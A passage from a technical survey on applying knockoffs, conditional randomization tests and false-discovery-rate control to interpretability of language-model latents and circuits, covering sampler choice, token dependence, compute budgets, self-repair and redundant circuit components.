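
Neither of these projects built a conditional sampler. Their models generate a whole activation vector from noise, so using such a vector to replace a component amounts to marginal resampling. Luo and colleagues can also add noise to a real activation and then remove it, which gives a vector close to the original, but this vector is not guaranteed to satisfy the swapping condition for knockoffs. Still, a version that held some latents fixed would have the advantage that passing its activations through the sparse autoencoder's encoder would produce exact zeros automatically.

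Ge and Lu (2025) use diffusion to make knockoffs in *DiffKnock*, but their construction has a serious flaw. They start each copy from noise that is independent of the real features, then adjust each copied column to have the same set of values as the original. The copies are therefore realistically related to one another but unrelated to the originals. Valid knockoffs can be independent of the originals only if the features are independent of each other. The swapping condition requires $(X_1, \tilde X_2)$ to have the same distribution as $(X_1, X_2)$, so if $\tilde X_2$ is independent of $X_1$, then $X_2$ must be too. Knockoffs made by shuffling rows have the same defect, and Barber and Candès found that they gave a false discovery rate of 45.6% against a target of 20%.

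Ge and Lu prove only that each copied column has the same distribution as its original. Their main check also compares the columns one at a time, so it can't reveal the flaw. In simulations with 1,000 observations of 50 features, the false discovery rate mostly stayed near or below the target of 0.2, but spiked as high as 0.3 in one scenario. Having 20 observations per feature may have helped the network separate important features from their correlated neighbours.

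### Matching samplers to sparse latents

| Sampler | Main assumption | Cost | Useful check | Fit to sparse latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Features are jointly normal | One covariance matrix | Correlation of each feature with its copy | Poor: no exact zeros |
| Hidden Markov | Features form a sequence | Low | Prediction of held-out features | Allows zeros, but latents have no order |
| Metropolized | Joint density is known | Many density evaluations per prompt | Share of proposals accepted | Good if the density is right |
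| Deep, adversarial or likelihood-based | The network learns the distribution | One network per set of features | Classifier that looks for swaps | Needs a separate on/off output |
| Conditional diffusion | Distribution is smooth | One model per tested feature | Rank of real values among draws | Needs a separate on/off step |
| Diffusion on whole activations | The model can learn to condition | Up to 5.6 GPU-days before conditioning | Fréchet distance, plus conditional checks | Encoder supplies the zeros |

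An easier approach is to test only a latent's on/off indicator, which records whether the latent is active. If the latent is null, its indicator is null too, so the CRT remains valid. The conditional model is then a classifier that predicts the probability that the latent is active from the other latents. The test can miss effects that depend on how strongly the latent activates, and the worst-case accuracy requirement is still severe. For a latent with a 5% chance of being active on each of 4,096 prompts, keeping the worst-case type I error inflation below 0.1 requires probabilities accurate to about 0.07 percentage points.

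Researchers can check a conditional model without labels. Any function of the other latents can serve as an artificial response, and latent $j$ is then null by construction. If the model's draws are right, the CRT's p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Activations are plentiful enough to make this check sensitive. With about a million of them, an error of 0.003 conditional standard deviations in a known direction would be three standard errors from zero. It is harder to choose artificial responses that reveal the errors that matter.

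*Robust inference with knockoffs* notes that checking one swap at a time is enough, because if swapping each single feature with its knockoff copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so does swapping any set of them.

### Tokens from the same text

The guarantees also require independent observations, but tokens from the same text are not independent. They share a topic and a style, and attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, a latent for legal language may be active throughout a contract and inactive throughout a recipe.

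Suppose a researcher records 100 tokens from each of 40 documents. A latent and the response are both constant within each document, and they are unrelated to each other and to everything else. The data contain only 40 independent observations, so the correlation between the latent and the response has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{40} = 0.16$. The CRT redraws the latent separately for each token, so the correlations in the redrawn data have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{4000} = 0.016$. A 5% test would therefore reject the true null hypothesis about 84% of the time.

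Real latents are less persistent than this, but even weak dependence can make an average over many tokens much less precise. If the correlation between any two tokens in the same document is 0.05, an average over 2,048 tokens is only as precise as an average over about 20 independent ones. Luo and colleagues trained on every position of documents up to 2,048 tokens long, but used one token per document when measuring Fréchet distance.

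Using one token per document is the simplest solution for tests as well. Prompts generated independently from templates, like those for indirect object identification, also avoid the problem if the researcher records a single position from each. Using every token would require redrawing a latent's values jointly across the whole document. The models used by Luo and colleagues and in the protein study can't produce such draws because they treat each position separately.

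### A budget for 512 latents

Testing 512 latents on 4,096 prompts with 5,119 resamples each, the number needed to detect a lone effect at a target of 0.1, involves

$$512 \times 5{,}119 \times 4{,}096 \approx 10.7 \text{ billion}$$

altered inputs. The cost depends on what the researcher has to compute for each one.

| Method | Runs of the language model | Other computation |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling with the model rerun each time | 10.7 billion | Little |
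| CRT on recorded outputs | 4,096 | 2.6 million computations of the statistic |
| Holdout test | 4,096 | One predictor to train, then up to 10.7 billion predictions |
| Knockoffs | 4,096 | One regression on 1,024 columns |
| One ablation per latent | 2.1 million | Little |

For a language model with 8 billion parameters and prompts of 25 tokens, one run takes about $4 \times 10^{11}$ operations. On a GPU that performs $10^{14}$ useful operations per second, 10.7 billion runs would take about 500 days, and one ablation per latent would take a little over two hours. Recording the outputs for the other three methods would take less than a minute. Starting each altered run at the layer that contains the latents would save some of this time.

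The holdout test takes much less compute than its 10.7 billion predictions suggest, because the predictor can be tiny compared with the language model. The grid method of Tansey and colleagues, with 100 values per latent on each prompt, would reduce the total to about 210 million predictions. Knockoffs take less compute still, even if the researcher repeats the draw and the regression 100 times to stabilise the results. *SelectPFN* (2026) notes that flexible importance scores such as DeepPINK's require training a new network for every dataset, and it aims instead to compute scores in a single pass through a pretrained network.

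These figures don't include the conditional model. Collecting 52 million independent activations for the linear model, with one token from each 25-token text, would take about two and a half days on the same GPU. Most laboratories can spare that much GPU time, and the researcher can reuse the activations for every later test at that layer. But the test is valid only if the model has the right form, and collecting more activations can't ensure that.

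Ablation with a constant or a marginal draw needs no conditional model. It also doesn't need thousands of draws per prompt, because one replacement on each of 4,096 independent prompts is enough for a confidence bound on the average effect.

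## From single features to circuits with redundant parts

Knockoffs, the CRT and most ablation studies examine components one at a time. A circuit is a claim about how components work together, usually expressed as a set of edges between them, such as the 68 that ACDC kept for the task of completing a later year. A researcher with a p-value for each edge could apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to edges as easily as to latents. But a mechanism with redundant parts can keep working when any one of them fails, so tests of single parts may miss it completely.

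### A conditional test of one edge

Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the input to a component $v$ is a sum of messages, one from the token embeddings and one from each earlier component. A conditional test of the edge from $u$ to $v$ would work as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record all the messages that $v$ receives.
2. Draw a new message $m^*$ from the distribution of $u$'s message given $v$'s other inputs.
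3. Rerun the model, giving $m^*$ to $v$ and the original message to every other component that reads from $u$.
4. Measure how much the output changes, and average over many prompts.

The rerun is essential because all later components read the same vector from $u$. Recorded activations may show that $u$'s output matters, but not which edge carries the effect.

The null hypothesis is that replacing the message in this way never changes the model's output. This means that the message gives $v$ no information that affects the output and isn't already in $v$'s other inputs. The hypothesis isn't about whether $u$ and $v$ are connected, because researchers already know the connections, and nearly every component can read from every earlier one.

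Taken literally, that is true of almost every edge. Circuit searches usually make one decision per edge for all word positions at once, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did. In that case $v$ also receives everything that $u$ reads, namely the embeddings and the outputs of all the components before $u$. Since $u$'s output is a fixed function of these, $v$'s other inputs determine the message exactly, whereas neurons in one layer only nearly determine each other. So $m^*$ always equals the original, and the test would have no power for any edge except perhaps those from the embeddings.

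A usable test has to condition on less, for instance only on what the message supposedly represents, as causal scrubbing does. This is fairly safe because the rerun changes only one edge, so if $v$ ignores the message, the output stays the same whatever replaces it. The null hypothesis can then be that the edge's effect is at most some size $\delta$. Controlling the false discovery rate would limit the share of reported edges whose individual effects are negligible, but not the number of important edges that the test misses.

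### Two identical bits

Suppose components $A$ and $B$ each copy the result $X$ of a fair coin toss, coded as 0 or 1, and the model returns $A$ OR $B$. The output always equals $X$. The table shows how often the output changes under different replacements, both for this model and for one that returns $A$ AND $B$.

| Replacement | Change with OR | Change with AND |
|---|---|---|
| Set $A$ to 0 | Never | 1/2 |
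| Set $A$ to 1 | 1/2 | Never |
| Marginal resampling of $A$ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conditional resampling of $A$ given $B$ | Never | Never |
| Resampling $A$ and $B$ together | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With OR, zero-ablating $A$ changes nothing because the output still equals $B$. Marginal resampling changes the output only when $X$ is 0 and the new value of $A$ is 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Conditional resampling always returns the original value of $A$, since $B$ determines $A$. Replacing both bits with copies of a new coin toss changes the output half the time.

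A researcher who zero-ablated $A$ and then $B$, restoring $A$ in between, would conclude that neither matters. Optimal ablation would give the same result, because the least harmful constant is 0 for OR and 1 for AND. Both bits would also be null in a CRT. Marginal resampling does better here, but it also fails when three components copy $X$ and the model takes a majority vote. Changing any one of them to any value has no effect, because the other two still form a majority.

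Patching between matched prompts has the same weakness, but the kind of gate it misses depends on the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, from denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. If $X$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, noising $A$ has no effect with OR, but denoising it does. With AND, the reverse is true. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising alone can't recover complete OR gates and that denoising alone can't recover complete AND gates.

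ACDC uses noising. With OR, it would delete whichever edge it visited first, because the other bit would preserve the output. It would then keep the other edge, because deleting that too would change the output. The resulting circuit would be faithful but contain only half of the mechanism.

A simple sum can behave in much the same way. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares patching with removing a component through its weights. In the smallest version of the paper's example, a model adds two components' values and decides by the sign of the total. Both values are 1 on the first input, for a total of 2, and $-\tfrac12$ on the second, for a total of $-1$. Patching either component from the first input into the second gives $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ and reverses the decision. Removing either component on the second input gives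 $-\tfrac12$, which leaves the decision unchanged. The effect of patching depends on the difference between a component's values on two inputs, while the effect of removal depends on its value on one, and Khemais proves that neither effect limits the other. Khemais also proves that removing a single component's contribution through its weights has the same effect as removing it from the activations. The disagreement is therefore due to the replacement value, and editing weights instead of activations wouldn't resolve it.

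### Self-repair in language models

Ablating an apparently important component of a real model often reduces performance less than expected, because later components change what they contribute. This is called self-repair. GPT-2 small has three main name-mover heads for indirect object identification and eight documented backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating the three main heads changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

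Self-repair isn't limited to this task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer can make another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) used marginal resampling on the heads of Pythia-1B, across a million tokens of ordinary text, and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The repair was imperfect, so ablation still had a small but noticeable effect. A test with enough prompts could detect such heads, but it would underestimate their importance, and some of the measured effects would probably fall below a threshold like $\delta$.

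Self-repair can occur without backup components. If one component adds 3 to the correct answer's score and a later component responds by subtracting 2, ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1. GPT-2 small has negative heads, which normally lower the correct name's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablating the name movers to two of these heads.

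Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works this way. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They then varied these neurons' activation by a dose $\lambda$, where $+1$ is the normal value, $-1$ is the value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For each later direction $r$, they measured its contribution to the correct answer and fitted a line,

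$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the direction contributes more as the original signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a bend instead of a line. Of 81 directions, 68 had slopes that differed significantly from zero with the false discovery rate controlled at 5%, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two other doses well. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit too. They chose the directions for their connection to words about truth or falsity, so the 81 aren't representative of the whole model. Still, the result suggests that many apparent backups are already active in the intact model, where researchers have some chance of detecting them.

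A truly dormant backup is harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model. A CRT on recorded outputs cannot distinguish them either, since neither component affects those outputs.

Their solution is to remove a known set of components $S$ and measure how much the effect of ablating another component $u$ grows:

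$$\mathrm{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the average size of the change in the model's output. In the OR example with zero ablation, removing $B$ never changes the output while $A$ is intact, but changes it in half of cases once $A$ is removed. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name movers and ranking the other 141 heads by how much their effects grew placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best score from the intact model did so 66.5% of the time. As a control, removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, gave only about 40%. However, average precision, which measures how many of the top-ranked heads are real backups, was just 0.557 out of 1.

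The growth score has no error rate, though a researcher could test on fresh prompts whether each head's growth exceeds a stated size. A bigger limitation is that someone has to supply $S$. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Its 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, so testing every combination is impractical.

Some tasks may have little redundancy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found circuits for the distinction between living and non-living things in four models, removed them, and searched the remaining edges again. The new circuits reproduced almost none of the models' behaviour. But the search used EAP-IG, and in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* the circuits EAP-IG found were much less faithful than ACDC circuits of the same size. *Where Animacy Lives* also notes that a backup could be too spread out for this search to find.

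### Several equally good circuits

If a network has redundant parts, several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and illustrates it with the same OR gate. If a researcher evaluates a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero, the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all reproduce the model's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

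In this example, more interventions narrow the choice to one circuit. Setting $A$ to 1 makes the model return 1 on every input. The circuit $\{B\}$ leaves out $A$, so it still predicts $X$, which is wrong when $X$ is 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, leaving only $\{A, B\}$. Extra interventions can only narrow the set of valid circuits, but the paper describes finding the right interventions in a large network as an open problem. Until that problem is solved, it recommends reporting the whole set of valid circuits instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

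Searches in real models also return many different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several settings of a circuit search in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a later year. Across 330 circuits, the search selected 464 of the 32,491 edges at least once. About half of these appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and only seven in more than 80%.

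Some of that variation could be error, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that very different circuits can perform equally well. It used a copying task in which a model repeats the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a sequence. The researchers ran ACDC three times on new examples with words of similar frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet when they tested each circuit on the examples for another, its accuracy barely changed, and the average accuracy ratio across five models ranged from 0.990 to 1.017. An edge found in only one circuit could be a mistake or one of several interchangeable routes, and a single search can't distinguish between the two.

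### Testing groups of components

One remedy is to test features in groups, as described in the previous section. In the OR example, $A$ and $B$ are each null given the other, but the pair isn't null. The pair's knockoff can be two copies of a new coin toss. The group knockoff filter compares each group with a joint knockoff copy and controls the expected share of selected groups that are null.

The researcher must choose the groups without looking at the response. Grouping components with correlated activations would put $A$ and $B$ together, but it would miss a dormant backup whose activation stays constant until another component fails. The conditioning set must also exclude the upstream components that determine the group's values. Larger groups are less informative, since a group containing every component would almost certainly pass.

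Hierarchical methods avoid committing to one group size. They arrange components in a tree of nested clusters, test clusters at every level, and report the smallest ones that the evidence supports. But ordinary counting makes little sense here, because rejecting the null hypothesis for $\{A\}$ implies rejecting it for every larger group that contains $A$. Organ, Kenney and Gu (2026), in *Hypergraph Variable Selection with False Discovery Rate Control*, count discoveries by how much they reveal about which variables matter. With $p$ variables there are $2^p$ possible sets of true ones. If $N(\mathcal{R})$ of these are consistent with a list of findings $\mathcal{R}$, the number of discoveries is

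$$\sigma(\mathcal{R}) = p - \log_2 N(\mathcal{R}).$$

A finding about one variable rules out half of the possibilities and counts as 1. A finding that at least one of two variables matters rules out only a quarter, so it counts as $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$.

This measure also works when groups overlap, as they do in a hypergraph, where an edge can join any number of points. Suppose a study of three heads finds that at least one of heads 1 and 2 matters, and at least one of heads 1 and 3. Five of the eight possible sets of heads are consistent with both findings, so the two findings together count as $3 - \log_2 5 \approx 0.68$ discoveries. The generalised false discovery rate is the expected ratio of $\sigma$ for the false findings to $\sigma$ for the whole list. Computing $\sigma$ exactly is infeasible for realistic problems, so Organ and colleagues estimate it by random sampling.

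Their method suits the problem of several valid circuits surprisingly well. A single finding about the pair $\{A, B\}$ is consistent with $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$, the same three circuits that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting. But the method assumes that a group matters only if it contains a variable that matters individually. In the majority-vote example, changing any one component never changes the output, so no component matters individually, although the group of three does. A finding about such a group is true, but the counting rule has no true finding about an individual component to measure.

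### Testing on prompts that the search did not use

A search favours circuits that happen to do well on the prompts it uses. The simplest fix is to find a circuit on one set of prompts and test it on another. The circuit is fixed before the new prompts are used, so ordinary p-values on them are valid. Splitting also reduces the number of tests to correct for. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, a lone finding needs a p-value of about 0.000003 if all 32,491 edges are tested, but only 0.0015 if the test is limited to the 68 edges that a search kept.

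This takes little effort when researchers can generate prompts from a template. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used 1,050 examples for each search, 225 separate ones for each test, and another 225 to choose ACDC's threshold. But if a circuit fails and the researcher revises it, testing the new version on the same prompts would bring back the original problem. Each revision needs fresh prompts or a method designed for reusing them. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* leaves data reuse and modified hypotheses as open questions for its own method.

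Testing on fresh prompts removes the advantage a circuit gets from luck, but it does not resolve redundancy. In the OR example, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ would each pass on any number of new inputs. The result for an individual edge also depends on which other components are active. Zero-ablating $A$ has no effect in the full model but changes the output half the time in a circuit that contains only $A$, so a researcher has to state which effect the test measures.

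### What counts as a false edge

When a behaviour has several valid circuits, an edge could count as false if no valid circuit contains it, or if at least one valid circuit omits it. Suppose that all 330 circuits for completing a later year were equally valid. Under the first definition, none of the 464 edges would be false. Under the second, at most seven edges could be true, so at least 61 edges in a 68-edge circuit, or about 90%, would be false discoveries.

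The looser definition is better for finding everything that can contribute to a behaviour, while the stricter one identifies the edges that no valid explanation can omit. A guarantee on the false discovery rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which definition it uses. Reporting a group as a single finding avoids some of this difficulty. For example, the claim "at least one of these two edges matters" is false only if neither edge matters, and it doesn't require the researcher to choose between them.

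No study appears to have used group knockoffs, or hierarchical or hypergraph control of false discoveries, on a neural circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps its search and test data separate, but its false discovery correction covers comparisons between circuits, not the edges within them. The corrections by Ahmad and colleagues, Wang, and Shi and colleagues cover individual directions, connections and edges, not groups. Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small would be a good first trial because researchers could check whether a group method recovers the three main name movers and their eight documented backups.
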